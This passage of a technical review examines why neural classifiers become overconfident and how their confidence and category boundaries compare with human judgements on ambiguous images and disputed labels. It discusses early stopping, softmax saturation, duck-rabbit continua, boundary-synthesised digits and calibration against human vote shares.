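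Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) analysed this case in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*. In their model, each example's label is random, with a probability that follows an S-shaped curve like P(B|x). They proved that if training continues indefinitely, the average squared difference between the classifier's probabilities and the true ones stays above a positive constant, and the classifier's expected cross-entropy on new examples grows without limit. This happens because ever-larger logits push every probability to 0 or 1, while the true probabilities lie in between. For A and B, even with the boundary in the right place, the average squared difference would end up at about 0.046, which means a typical error of 0.21 in the classifier's probability.

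Stopping the same training at the right moment avoids this. Wu and colleagues show that the classifier's probabilities then approach the true ones as the number of examples grows. The right moment depends on the true weights, which nobody knows in practice, so the theorem describes what ideal tuning could achieve. In their simulation, with 1,000 examples and 2,000 measurements per example, the error rate also rose once the classifier fitted all the training labels, so long training can put the boundary in a worse place as well as make the classifier too steep.

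These theorems are about linear classifiers, and Soudry and colleagues extend theirs to deep networks only in a restricted setting. Real training also stops after a finite number of steps and often includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights that limits the size of the logits. If the logits are still too large by the same factor everywhere, temperature scaling, which divides them all by a constant after training, corrects the confidence without changing any predicted class.

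### High confidence far from all the data

Confidence falls near a boundary, but it may not fall as an input moves away from the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that in a ReLU network it usually rises instead. A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into finitely many flat-sided regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input. A straight path outwards from an all-black image, where every number is zero, can't return to a region it has left, because the regions are convex, so it eventually enters one that it never leaves. From there on, each logit changes at its own constant rate. The gap between the logit with the highest rate and the others grows without limit, so confidence approaches 1.

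The proof works for almost every direction, provided that no two categories have identical weights in the final region. It doesn't apply to radial basis function networks, for example, where the scores fade as the input moves away from stored training points and the probabilities become nearly equal.

The proof also assumes that inputs can be scaled without limit, but pixel values must lie between 0 and 1. Hein and colleagues therefore took images of random noise and multiplied their pixel values until the network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. Most of the resulting images had values outside the valid range. But when the team moved those values back into range, all four ordinary networks they tested still had more than 95% confidence on at least 98.7% of the images.

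Less contrived images give a milder result. The CIFAR-10 network's average confidence fell from 95% on its own test photographs to 80% on photographs of house numbers and 83% on blurred noise. None of the ten categories fits a house number, so 10% confidence in each would have been more sensible.

In *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) investigated why softmax confidence drops on unfamiliar images. They compared random pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar image and measured how often the unfamiliar one got lower confidence. This happened in 75% to 99% of pairs, depending on the dataset and architecture, compared with 50% for guessing. Methods designed to detect unfamiliar images typically add only 1 to 5 percentage points.

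One explanation is that a deep network mainly picks out the features that distinguish its training categories. An unfamiliar image tends to contain few of these features, or odd combinations of them, so its feature values in the last layer tend to be small. Because the constants that the last layer adds are also usually small, feature values near zero produce logits that are close together. The image is therefore near the boundaries, even if it looks nothing like a mixture of two categories.

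The arrangement of the boundaries also affects confidence. Pearce and colleagues trained small networks on three of the MNIST digits, with the last layer's weights either learned or fixed in various patterns, and tested them on pictures of clothing. Accuracy on the digits was about 99.5% for every pattern. But confidence separated clothing from digits well only when the weights were learned or pointed in evenly spaced directions.

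The two groups mean different things by "far from the training data". Hein and colleagues proved their theorem for inputs with ever-larger pixel values, whereas Pearce and colleagues studied valid images of unfamiliar things. Pearce's group found that confidence fails to flag such images mainly because their features overlap with those of the training images, and less because the logits keep growing outside the training region.

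### What softmax hides

Once one logit is well ahead, further changes in its lead barely affect the softmax confidence. A lead of 10 gives a confidence of 0.99995, and a lead of 20 gives 0.999999998. This flattening is called saturation. *Softmax Is Not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with two photographs from CIFAR-100, a collection with 100 categories. A network classified the first correctly with a confidence of 1.0. Its confidence on the second was 0.998, even though it ranked the correct category 27th.

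They propose using a quantity called the free energy, F, which comes straight from the logits. In its simplest form,

−F(x) = log Σ_k e^(f_k(x))

When one logit dominates, −F is almost equal to that logit. For the two photographs, −F was 32.49 and 14.08, although their softmax confidences were nearly equal. Adding 100 to every logit raises −F by 100 but leaves the softmax output unchanged.

To test whether this extra information is useful, Akhavan Attar and colleagues applied it to conformal prediction, a method that gives a set of categories for each image in place of a single answer. The method uses held-out examples to set a threshold so that the set contains the correct category with a chosen frequency, called the coverage. Smaller sets are more informative. The team multiplied each category's score by a number that is close to −F when −F is large, which shrinks the sets for images with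 high −F and enlarges them for images with low −F. Here are the average set sizes for APS, a standard scoring rule:

| Dataset | Coverage | APS alone | APS with energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 90% | 3.17 | 3.16 |
| CIFAR-100 | 99% | 25.79 | 22.90 |
| ImageNet | 90% | 1.60 | 1.66 |
| ImageNet | 99% | 39.08 | 32.93 |
| Places365 | 90% | 7.56 | 7.11 |
| Places365 | 99% | 46.81 | 40.73 |

At 99% coverage the sets shrank by 11% to 16%, while at 90% the effect was small or absent. The sets shrank more when some categories had far fewer training examples than others (from 45.1 to 34.8 categories on CIFAR-100 at 99%). The CIFAR-100 network was also tested on photographs from Places365, a collection of scenes, for which large sets are appropriate. With the threshold for 90% coverage, the average APS set grew from 6.2 categories to 86.8, but the average set under a related rule, RAPS, grew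 only from 3.7 to 5.5. The benefit for unfamiliar images therefore depends heavily on the scoring rule.

Akhavan Attar and colleagues interpret high −F as a sign that an input is familiar, but training with cross-entropy alone doesn't guarantee this. In the example of A and B, the logits x and −x give −F = 0.69 at x = 0 and −F = 10 at x = 10, where there are practically no objects. Replacing them with −(x − 1)²/2 for B and −(x + 1)²/2 for A keeps the gap at 2x, so every probability and every cross-entropy penalty stays the same. Yet −F is now the logarithm of the true density of objects, apart from a constant, and it falls steeply far from the data. Whether −F tracks familiarity therefore has to be checked for each kind of network, and the experiments suggest that it often does for photographs.

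### Why some sharpness is optimal

A steep rise in confidence isn't an error in itself. Suppose the measurements for A and B still centre on −1 and +1 but have a variance of 0.2 instead of 1. The two bell curves then overlap much less, and the true class probability becomes

P(B|x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−10x))

The network with logits 5x and −5x, which was badly overconfident before, is now exactly right.

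Sharpness inside the network can be useful even when the output should change slowly. Suppose a hidden layer represents x through the activity of many slightly noisy units, so that later layers can recover x only to within about 0.3. With the original variance of 1, an error of that size hardly matters at x = 3, where the object is almost certainly a B, but at x = 0 it can move the probability of B from 0.50 to 0.65. A layer with limited precision should therefore represent x most precisely near the boundary.

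Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2025), in *Category learning in deep neural networks*, make this argument precise. They show that minimising average cross-entropy involves two tasks: the hidden layers should retain as much information as possible about the category, and the output should estimate the true class probability. For a layer with many units and little noise, they derive

information lost to noise ≈ ½ ∫ [F_cat(x) / F_code(x)] P(x) dx

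where P(x) is the density of inputs. F_code, the neural Fisher information, measures how strongly the layer's activity responds to a small change in x, relative to the noise. F_cat, the categorical Fisher information, measures how strongly the category probabilities respond to the same change:

F_cat(x) = Σ_y P′(y|x)² / P(y|x)

The prime denotes the derivative with respect to x. To keep the loss small, F_code should be large wherever F_cat is large.

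For A and B, write p for P(B|x). The probability of A is 1 − p, and its derivative is −p′, so

F_cat = p′²/p + p′²/(1 − p) = p′² / (p(1 − p))

Since p = 1/(1 + e^(−2x)), its derivative is p′ = 2p(1 − p), and therefore

F_cat = 4p(1 − p)

F_cat is 1.0 at x = 0, 0.42 at x = 1 and 0.07 at x = 2. How closely F_code should follow F_cat depends on what limits the layer's precision. Under one constraint that Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal consider, the best choice is F_code = F_cat. The layer's ability to distinguish neighbouring values of x is proportional to the square root of F_code, so with this choice it would be nearly four times as great at x = 0 as at x = 2.

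Psychologists have long known a similar effect in people, called categorical perception. Two stimuli are easier to tell apart when they lie on opposite sides of a category boundary than when they differ by the same amount within one category. To look for this effect in a network, Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal created a series of 31 images that gradually turns a handwritten 4 into a 9. They interpolated between the two digits in the hidden space of another network, trained to reconstruct digits, instead of blending the pixels, so that the intermediate images still looked like handwriting.

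They then trained a classifier on MNIST, with two hidden layers of 256 ReLU units and some noise in the second, and measured F_code along the series. Averaged over ten training runs, F_code was highest around the point where the output switched from 4 to 9. A series from 1 to 7 gave the same pattern, and so did a network with four hidden layers. These are small networks. The theory assumes that networks learn from the full distribution of inputs rather than a finite sample, but the experiments suggest that the effect doesn't depend on that assumption.

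### The peak can lie beside the boundary

Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal found that when one category varies more than the other, the peak of F_cat shifts from the boundary towards the more variable category. Suppose the measurements again centre on −1 and +1, but with standard deviations of 1 for A and 2 for B. The boundary between the centres is then at x = 0.24, while F_cat peaks at x = 0.81, where the probability of B is 0.72. With standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.9, the two points are only about 0.1 apart. A network whose response is strongest slightly to one side of its boundary may therefore be representing the categories well.

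### A stretched representation and an over-steep output

A network can stretch the region around a boundary in its hidden layer without making its output steeper than the true class probability. In the theory of Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal, the hidden layer stretches this region, but the best output still follows P(B|x) because the output weights can compensate. If the hidden layer makes distances near the boundary ten times larger relative to its noise, output weights one-tenth the size keep the confidence curve the same and reduce the effect of the noise on it.

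Wu and colleagues describe excessive growth in the output, which makes confidence too high without making the representation more precise. Detecting it requires comparing confidence with the true class probability, and measurements of hidden activity can't replace that comparison. Nobody knows the true class probability for the images between 4 and 9, so the MNIST experiment is evidence of expansion inside the network but doesn't show whether the output was too steep.

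## Do people and classifiers divide ambiguous images in the same place?

People and classifiers divide ambiguous images in only roughly the same place. On a series of generated images that gradually turns a duck into a rabbit, classifiers switch their answer somewhat earlier than people do. Images generated to lie on a network's boundary sometimes divide people too, but people agree almost completely on many of them. How closely people and classifiers match depends on which two categories the image lies between and how the experimenters made it.

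### Measuring where an observer draws the line

Psychologists measure a person's category boundary with a continuum, a series of stimuli that runs from one category to the other. They show the stimuli in random order, and the observer must choose one of two labels for each. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal used a continuum from 4 to 9 to look for categorical perception, but only a network classified it.

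The curve that relates a stimulus's position α to the share of answers for one label is called the psychometric function. It is usually S-shaped, and a common choice is to fit a logistic curve:

P(rabbit | α) = λ + (1 − 2λ) / (1 + e^(−β(α − m)))

Here m is the point of equal choice, where both answers are equally common, and β sets the steepness. The constant λ allows for slips, such as pressing the wrong key, so the curve levels off at λ and 1 − λ instead of 0 and 1. The slope at m is (1 − 2λ)β/4.

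In the example of objects A and B, the true probability of B has m = 0 and a slope of 0.5. The network with logits 5x and −5x also has m = 0, but its slope is 2.5. The one with logits x − 0.3 and 0.3 − x has the correct slope, but its m is 0.3.

A curve fitted to a group's pooled answers can be more gradual than the curve of any one person in it. If one person switches abruptly at 0.4 and another at 0.5, their pooled answers are evenly split between those points, so the group looks hesitant although neither person is. Fitting each person's curve separately and then averaging the slopes avoids this.

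### From duck to rabbit

Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, applied this method to both people and classifiers. Their continuum starts from words. CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, turns "a duck" and "a rabbit" into two lists of numbers called embeddings, which the team mixed:

embedding(α) = (1 − α) × duck + α × rabbit

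Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, turned each mixture into pictures. The team used five values of α from 0.3 to 0.7 and six settings of the guidance scale, which controls how strongly the text influences the picture. Ten random starting points for each combination gave 300 images.

Twenty people saw each image for half a second and then chose "duck" or "rabbit". Hu and colleagues discarded one person's data because the answers were unrealistic, leaving 19 people who each gave about 50 answers per guidance scale.

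The team ran the same images through eight classifiers trained on ImageNet. ImageNet has no plain "duck" label, so they averaged the probabilities of its two kinds of duck, did the same for its three kinds of rabbit and hare, and rescaled the two averages to add up to 1. They used these as the probabilities of "duck" and "rabbit" to draw a random answer for each image. They did this 19 times to simulate 19 participants per classifier, then fitted the simulated participants' curves in the same way as the human ones.

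At guidance scale 10, the eight classifiers' slopes ranged from 6.47 to 9.20, compared with 6.35 for people. The table shows five of the classifiers, including the extremes for both slope and bias. Bias is m − 0.5, so a negative value means that the observer switches to "rabbit" before the mixture is half rabbit.

| Observer | Bias | Slope | Printed 95% interval for the slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | −0.031 | 6.35 | 4.50 to 6.00 |
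| AlexNet | −0.059 | 6.47 | 4.46 to 6.03 |
| CORnet-S | −0.090 | 7.46 | 5.35 to 7.03 |
| ResNet-50 | −0.070 | 8.39 | 6.14 to 7.87 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | −0.066 | 8.75 | 6.47 to 8.28 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.065 | 9.20 | 6.89 to 8.63 |

### How far apart the boundaries are

People's point of equal choice is α = 0.469, and the classifiers' points lie 0.03 to 0.06 below it. Hu and colleagues emphasise that people's boundary is closer to the middle of the continuum, α = 0.5. But people's point is a better standard than α = 0.5, which is only the midpoint between two CLIP embeddings and may not produce a picture that looks half duck and half rabbit.

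On the fitted human curve with λ set to zero, about 27% of human answers would be "rabbit" at the position where ResNet-50 is evenly split. Across the eight classifiers, this figure ranges from about 18% to 33%. People would therefore usually, but not always, call an image on a classifier's boundary a duck.

On 120 images made from the pure prompts, seven classifiers made no errors and AlexNet made one, so the gap doesn't come from a general failure to recognise generated animals. It could still come partly from how the team combined the labels. For example, ImageNet has a separate label for geese, so any probability a network assigns to that label for a hybrid doesn't count towards "duck".

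Varying a physical property is another way to avoid a midpoint defined by CLIP. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which the corners of a rectangle become gradually rounder. Qwen and Gemma 3, two models that take images and answer in text, were equally likely to choose "angular" or "round" at 0.73 and 0.38 respectively. These two capable models divide the same series in very different places, and we would need human answers to the same shapes to tell which is closer to people.

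In *(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?*, Takatsuki, Doi and colleagues (2026) rotated the duck-rabbit drawing in steps of one degree and measured the probabilities that five multimodal language models gave to bird and rabbit words. All five favoured the duck when the drawing was upright, and a slight rotation made them favour the rabbit. Because the drawing may have been in the models' training data, the team also generated 50 new images of the same kind. Depending on the model, the favoured animal switched at some angle for 37 to 44 of these images, much as people's answers did in an earlier experiment.

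Near the point where two animals were equally likely to be chosen, the model studied most closely still nearly always named a single animal. Answers that named more than one animal received only about 10% of the probability, compared with at least 98% for pictures of a duck and a rabbit side by side. An even split in probability between two animals doesn't mean that the model reports the image as ambiguous.

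### Are classifiers really sharper than people?

The slopes are harder to compare than the locations. A simulated participant's answers follow the classifier's softmax probabilities, so logits that have grown too large in training make the participant's curve steeper. A steep curve may so reflect overconfidence rather than a finer ability to tell ducks from rabbits. Inattention and fatigue also distort people's slopes by making their answers more random.

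The simulated participants also differ only through random sampling, whereas the 19 people differ in eyesight, attention and habits. The intervals for the two groups therefore measure different kinds of uncertainty.

At guidance scale 10, all nine slopes lie above their own printed 95% intervals, which shouldn't happen if slope and interval describe the same quantity. The midpoint of each interval is 16% to 19% below its slope. A difference this regular suggests a common cause, perhaps that the team computed the slopes and intervals in different ways, and it would not change the order of the observers. Judged by the intervals alone, six of the classifiers are steeper than people, CORnet-S overlaps with people, and AlexNet is practically identical to them.

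Even valid intervals would be based on only a few values of α. With λ at zero, a slope of 6.35 means that the share of "rabbit" answers rises from 25% to 75% within 0.09 units of α, and a slope of 9.20 means that it does so within 0.06. The tested values were 0.1 apart, so most of the information about the slope comes from the images at 0.4 and 0.5, and the rest comes from assuming a logistic formula.

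Results from a second continuum, from elephant to rabbit, with twenty other people, weaken the case for a general difference between people and classifiers. At guidance scale 10, all eight classifiers had steeper slopes than people (7.68 to 8.76, against 7.04), but four were less steep than people at 12.5, and five at 15. The difference in location isn't consistent either. At guidance scale 10, people's bias was only −0.006, while the classifiers' ranged from −0.035 to 0.027, but at the lowest guidance scale, people were farther from the midpoint than seven of the classifiers.

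### Images made on a network's boundary

Hu and colleagues chose images without using any classifier's boundary. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated images of handwritten digits at classifiers' boundaries and tested whether people would also disagree about which digit they showed. They used five classifiers trained on MNIST and steered an image generator in two ways.

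Half of the images came from a method they call uncertainty guidance, which uses one classifier. To make an image between 3 and 7, the generator reduces the penalty

−½ log p(3) − ½ log p(7)

which is smallest when the classifier gives each digit a probability of 0.5. The other half came from controversial guidance, which uses two classifiers and pushes one towards 3 and the other towards 7. The team kept an image only if both were more than 90% confident in their different answers. Such an image lies on neither network's boundary but well inside opposing regions.

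Noise can also satisfy these conditions, so Wei and colleagues first had people judge whether each of 20,000 generated images was a digit. They trained a network to predict these judgements, then used it to steer the generator and to reject images scored at 0.5 or lower. The filter makes the final images more useful for studying people, but also less representative of the whole boundary, much of which may run through images that nobody would call a digit.

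Four hundred people then labelled the images with any digit from 0 to 9. After the team excluded those who failed too many checks on clear digits, 246 people remained, with 116,715 answers to 19,943 images. The team sorted the images by the shares of answers, p₁ and p₂, that went to the two intended digits:

- *success*: p₁ + p₂ is at least 80%, and the smaller share is at least 10%
- *bias*: p₁ + p₂ is at least 80%, but the smaller share is below 10%
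- *failure*: p₁ + p₂ is below 80%

Success and bias cases together made up close to 80% of the images, which Wei and colleagues take as evidence that their method guides human recognition. But people mostly agreed on the bias cases, even though these images were borderline for a network or disputed between two. Each image received about six answers, and with six answers an image counts as bias only if at least five people chose the same digit and nobody chose the other target.

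The success criterion is lenient. One dissenting vote in six is 17%, so a 5-to-1 split counts as success, although many people would call that digit clear. The team also reports that more than half of the images had an entropy above zero, but this is even weaker evidence because it only requires that the answers weren't unanimous. Even if every digit were clear, a 5% error rate would give about a quarter of the images at least one wrong answer out of six.

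The success rate was above 35% for the digit pairs 1 and 7, 1 and 2, and 4 and 9, but below 3% for 1 and 8, 2 and 9, and 7 and 8. A network has a boundary between 7 and 8, as it does between 4 and 9, and the generator can find images there. But there are few handwritten shapes that people could read as either a 7 or an 8.

Images generated to make two networks confidently disagree (controversial guidance) divided people more often than images generated to make a single network unsure (uncertainty guidance). When two networks disagreed, people chose the digit intended for CORNet or VGG nearly 60% of the time, but chose the digit intended for a simpler network, the multi-layer perceptron, only about 30% of the time. VGG and the perceptron had almost the same accuracy on ordinary digits (98.2% and 98.3%), so accuracy didn't show which network's boundary was closer to people's.

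### What fine-tuning on human answers adds

Wei and colleagues next trained their classifiers further on the human answers, mixed with ordinary MNIST digits. For VGG, the rank correlation between the entropy of the network's probabilities and the entropy of people's answers rose from 0.08 to 0.74. Accuracy in predicting people's choices on the generated images rose by about 20 percentage points on average, while accuracy on ordinary digits barely changed.

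The low starting figure partly reflects how the team selected the images. The team built about 30% of them with VGG, and the filter kept only those on which VGG was either almost evenly split or more than 90% confident. That leaves little natural variation in VGG's uncertainty to correlate with anything. But the team built the other 70% with other networks, so the selection is unlikely to explain the whole result. The rise to 0.74 shows that the images contain the information needed to predict where people will disagree and that a small network can learn to use it, but it isn't evidence that the original boundary was in the right place.

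Some of the human disagreement also reflected consistent differences between individuals. Fine-tuning a copy of the network on one person's answers improved its predictions for 241 of the 246 people. In a further experiment, the team made images meant to divide particular pairs among 18 participants. The two people in a pair chose different target digits only about 3 percentage points more often than with the first set of images, but when they differed, it was in the predicted direction about 12 points more often. Random slips would not produce that pattern, so people too seem to have slightly different boundaries, even for digits.

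Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability*, repeated the approach with generated faces and six emotions. They kept 66 of 100 participants, who gave 22,450 answers to 1,678 images, or about 13 per image. Success and bias cases again added up to nearly 80%, but the criteria differed from those for digits. The two intended emotions together needed only 60% of the answers, and success required more than 25% for each. A bias case here therefore doesn't imply that people nearly all agreed, as it does for digits. For example, an image intended to be ambiguous between fear and surprise would count as bias if 60% of people saw fear, 20% surprise and 20% anger.

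The face images are also less closely tied to the boundary. The team kept an image if the network's scores for both emotions were in the top quarter of those emotions' scores on a set of real photographs, and two scores can both be that high without being equal. After fine-tuning on human answers, the correlation between human and network entropy rose from 0.26 to 0.85 for one of the three classifiers, which is higher than the final correlation for digits.

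### Images that make two networks disagree

Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) introduced the idea of using disagreement between networks in *Controversial stimuli*. They started from random noise and adjusted it until one network classified it as, for example, a 7 and another as a 3. Whatever people answer, at least one network must fail to match them, so human judgements of such images can separate models that agree on every ordinary test image. Images made using MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks trained only to classify were often unrecognisable to people. Networks that had also learned what images of each category look like predicted human judgements best, but none predicted them as well as other people's answers did.

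Those networks differed from the rest in more than their training goal. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, therefore kept the architecture fixed and varied only the balance between learning to classify images and learning what they look like. On CIFAR-10 photographs, an intermediate balance matched the distribution of human labels most closely.

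In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) made 1,008 images on which pairs of adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers disagreed, such as "lion" against "race car". They searched the outputs of an image generator, instead of all possible pixel values, to get images that people can recognise. Sixty people chose between the two labels, and each image received ten answers. Each of the four classifiers matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, whereas the majority answer of the other participants matched a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

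The figures near 50% are less damning than they look, because their average has to be about 50% whatever people choose. Each image pitted two of the four classifiers against each other, and every answer agrees with exactly one of them. An individual classifier could still have scored much higher. In a simulation, a classifier whose probabilities matched human choices scored 85.5% to 87.9%. The experiment therefore shows that none of the four was clearly closer to people than the others.

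Classifiers that played no part in making the images give a fairer estimate of how much classifiers and people disagree in general. Reznik and colleagues tested 17 such classifiers, also adversarially trained, and found that they agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The more robust of the 17 did not match people any better. This makes sense because adversarial training fixes a classifier's answer only in a small neighbourhood of each training image, and these images lie well outside those neighbourhoods.

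### Ordinary photographs

Generated images may exaggerate the mismatch, since they often lie where training data are sparse. In *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, Singh and Pakrashi (2026) compared eight networks with people on real photographs, using two datasets with many human labels per image. FER+ contains faces with up to ten labels each for the emotion shown, and CIFAR-10H adds about fifty human labels to each CIFAR-10 test image. When the networks disagree about a photograph, it lies on different sides of their boundaries.

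At least one person disagreed with the others on 88% of the faces that divided the networks, and on 59% of those that didn't. For CIFAR-10H, the figures are 84% and 60%. With fifty labels per image, a 1% rate of accidental mislabeling would produce at least one dissenting label on about 40% of perfectly clear images, so the difference between the two figures in each pair is more informative than the figures themselves.

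Disagreement among networks is a useful sign that people will disagree too, but agreement among networks doesn't mean that an image is clear. On 33.5% of the faces and 50.4% of the CIFAR-10H images, all eight networks gave the same answer but people gave more than one.

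## Does a classifier's confidence match human disagreement?

A classifier's confidence usually doesn't match human disagreement very well. When people disagree about an input, classifiers tend to be more confident than the split in opinion warrants, and the standard method of correcting their confidence leaves much of the excess in place. Corrections that use people's individual votes work better on average, but most of them do little to show which inputs people would dispute.

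### Calibration, and what its average can hide

Of all the inputs on which a calibrated classifier's confidence is 0.8, it labels 80% correctly:

P(answer is correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p

Few inputs get exactly the same confidence, so researchers sort them into bins, such as 0.8 to 0.9, and compare accuracy with average confidence in each bin. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap, weighted by the number of inputs in each bin:

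ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / N) × |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

Here |B_m| is the number of inputs in bin m, and N is the total number of inputs.

Borderline inputs are often rare, so a classifier can be well calibrated on average but badly overconfident on them. Suppose a classifier has a confidence of 0.97 on each of 1,000 photographs. It labels 99% of the 950 clear ones correctly but only 60% of the 50 borderline ones. Its overall accuracy is 97.05%, so its ECE is almost zero, but its confidence on the borderline photographs is 37 percentage points too high.

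A classifier can be perfectly calibrated without using the input to set its confidence. In the example of objects A and B, the best possible classifier is right 84% of the time. If its confidence were 0.84 on every object, its ECE would be zero, even though its probability of being right is 0.55 at x = 0.1 and 0.998 at x = 3.

### Why a majority vote is the wrong target

Suppose 70% of experts call a skin lesion A and 30% call it B. Most datasets record only the winner, so the label is A, exactly as if everyone had agreed. If p is the classifier's probability for A, the cross-entropy penalty against this label is −log p, which keeps falling until p reaches 1. A penalty that uses the experts' shares is

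−0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p)

and it is lowest where 0.7/p = 0.3/(1 − p), which gives p = 0.7.

Majority voting also removes the overlap between categories. If a large panel labelled each object A or B by majority vote, every object with x above zero would become a B and every other object an A. These labels are perfectly separable, so training would keep increasing the logits without end, even with unlimited data.

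A confidence near 1 can be a good forecast of a panel's majority verdict even when the experts disagree. If each of 51 experts independently has a 70% chance of saying A, the majority will say A more than 99% of the time. But the same confidence is a poor forecast of what the next expert will say, and it doesn't show that the case is disputed.

Accuracy has a similar problem. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that uncertain reference answers lower even an expert's measured performance. In the example above, an expert who judges such lesions just as colleagues do would match the recorded label only 70% of the time.

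### Temperature scaling with the wrong labels

Temperature scaling divides every logit by a constant called the temperature, T. For the photograph with logits of 2, 1 and 0, setting T = 2 lowers the confidence from 0.67 to 0.51. A temperature below 1 raises confidence. Practitioners choose the T that gives the lowest average cross-entropy on held-out examples, normally labeled by majority vote.

Tao, Luo and colleagues built a small example in which this procedure backfires (*Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, 2026). Points in a plane form three clusters. The labels in the left and right clusters are unanimous. In the middle cluster, 70% of labels are category 1 and 30% are category 2, so the majority label is always category 1. They used majority labels both to train a small network and to fit the temperature. The best temperature was 0.62, which made the network more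 confident, and the ECE against majority labels fell from 3.25% to 1.11%.

Tao and colleagues then measured the ECE against the label distribution. They drew a random label for each point according to the shares, computed the ECE, and averaged it over 100 draws. Scaling raised this error from 6.26% to 9.64%. If the clusters are equally large, a network that was certain of every answer would score about 10%, because it would be 30 points too confident on a third of the data. The scaled network was therefore close to complete certainty. Two other standard corrections, Platt scaling and histogram binning, gave errors of 9.70% and 9.65%.

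Fitting the temperature T to majority labels makes T too low to match the votes when the classifier picks the majority's category and is already more confident than the share of people who chose it. Suppose a classifier choosing between two categories has a confidence of 0.90 on an image, and 70% of people agree with its answer. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 2.6 would lower the confidence to 0.70. But the penalty against the majority label always gets smaller as T decreases, so every image of this kind favors a lower temperature than the one that would match the votes.

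Tao and colleagues also argue that the error grows with disagreement, which they measure by the entropy of the votes:

H(x) = −Σ_k π_k(x) log π_k(x)

where π_k(x) is the share of people who choose category k. Entropy is zero when everyone agrees. They assume that the majority's share falls as entropy rises, while the classifier's confidence stays roughly constant. A confidence of 0.95 is then 5 points too high where 90% of people agree and 35 points too high where 60% do.

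Constant confidence is a strong assumption, since a classifier that handled borderline inputs well would be less confident on them. If its confidence fell as fast as the majority's share, the gap wouldn't grow. Tao and colleagues suggest that their result is conservative if the assumption fails, but this is true only if confidence rises with disagreement. Their measurements are better evidence, because the gap between the scaled confidence and the human share rose steadily with entropy in all three combinations of dataset and network they plotted.

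### Photographs, sentences and skin images

Tao and colleagues tested temperature scaling on four datasets with two networks each. Two of the datasets, CIFAR-10H and ChaosNLI, contain real human votes. In ChaosNLI, 100 people judged each pair of sentences, deciding whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. However, these pairs were chosen because earlier annotators had disagreed on them.

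The votes for the two sets of skin images, ISIC 2019 and DermaMNIST, are simulated. The team generated nine and five artificial readers per image, with error rates based on published agreement among dermatologists. The table gives the ECE against the label distribution:

| Dataset and network | Votes | No correction | Temperature fitted to majority labels | Temperature fitted to vote shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
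| CIFAR-10H, ResNet-50 | real | 4.97% | 4.29% | 1.51% |
| CIFAR-10H, ViT-B/16 | real | 4.99% | 4.48% | 0.85% |
| ChaosNLI, RoBERTa-Large | real | 27.79% | 10.55% | 3.22% |
| ChaosNLI, DeBERTa-v3 | real | 35.97% | 11.63% | 3.45% |
| ISIC 2019, EfficientNet-B4 | simulated | 25.87% | 18.72% | 9.76% |
| ISIC 2019, ViT-S/16 | simulated | 21.28% | 17.04% | 7.10% |
| DermaMNIST, ResNet-18 | simulated | 34.56% | 22.25% | 5.13% |
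| DermaMNIST, ViT-S/16 | simulated | 37.55% | 24.65% | 3.29% |

Unlike in the three-cluster example, scaling with majority labels always reduced the error, but it left about two to seven times as much error as a temperature fitted to the vote shares. On the ResNet-50, the temperature was 2.03 with majority labels and 3.18 with vote shares. Tao and colleagues also tried a more flexible correction that mixes all the logits through a full matrix of weights. When fitted to majority labels, it did worse than a single temperature in seven of the eight cases.

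The simulated readers' mistakes depend only on the consensus diagnosis. For example, 14% of them call a melanoma a mole, whether the image is clear or difficult. The skin results therefore show how majority labels distort average confidence when readers disagree at realistic rates, but they can't show whether confidence is lower on the images that real readers would disagree about more.

Real votes on individual skin images are scarce. In the public SCIN collection of patients' own photographs, three dermatologists reviewed 716 cases. All three judged the photographs usable in 318 cases, but *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) could reconstruct who had given which diagnosis in only 78.

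Matching the vote shares on average takes little human data. When Tao and colleagues fitted the temperature to one randomly chosen vote per example, the error was within 0.6 percentage points of the error from using all the votes. On the ResNet-50, fitting to one random vote per photograph gave an error of 1.45%, while fitting to the majority of about 51 votes gave 4.29%. Single random votes are noisier than majority labels, but across thousands of photographs they preserve the rate at which people disagree with the majority, which the majority labels omit.

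They also tried a method that uses no individual votes. It moves a fixed part of each majority label's probability to the other categories, and the network's average uncertainty sets the amount. This lowered the ResNet-50's ECE to 1.57%. The method treats clear and disputed photographs alike, so a low ECE evidently doesn't require information about which photographs people dispute.

### Is calibration error meaningful when people disagree?

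Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, object to using ECE for such data. They imagine a perfect model of human opinion, whose probabilities equal the vote shares on every input. Its top category is always the majority's, so its accuracy against majority labels is 100%, but its confidence is below 1 wherever people disagree. ECE counts this gap between accuracy and confidence as an error. On the part of ChaosNLI they used, the perfect model had an ECE of 0.25, while an ordinary RoBERTa network had 0.14.

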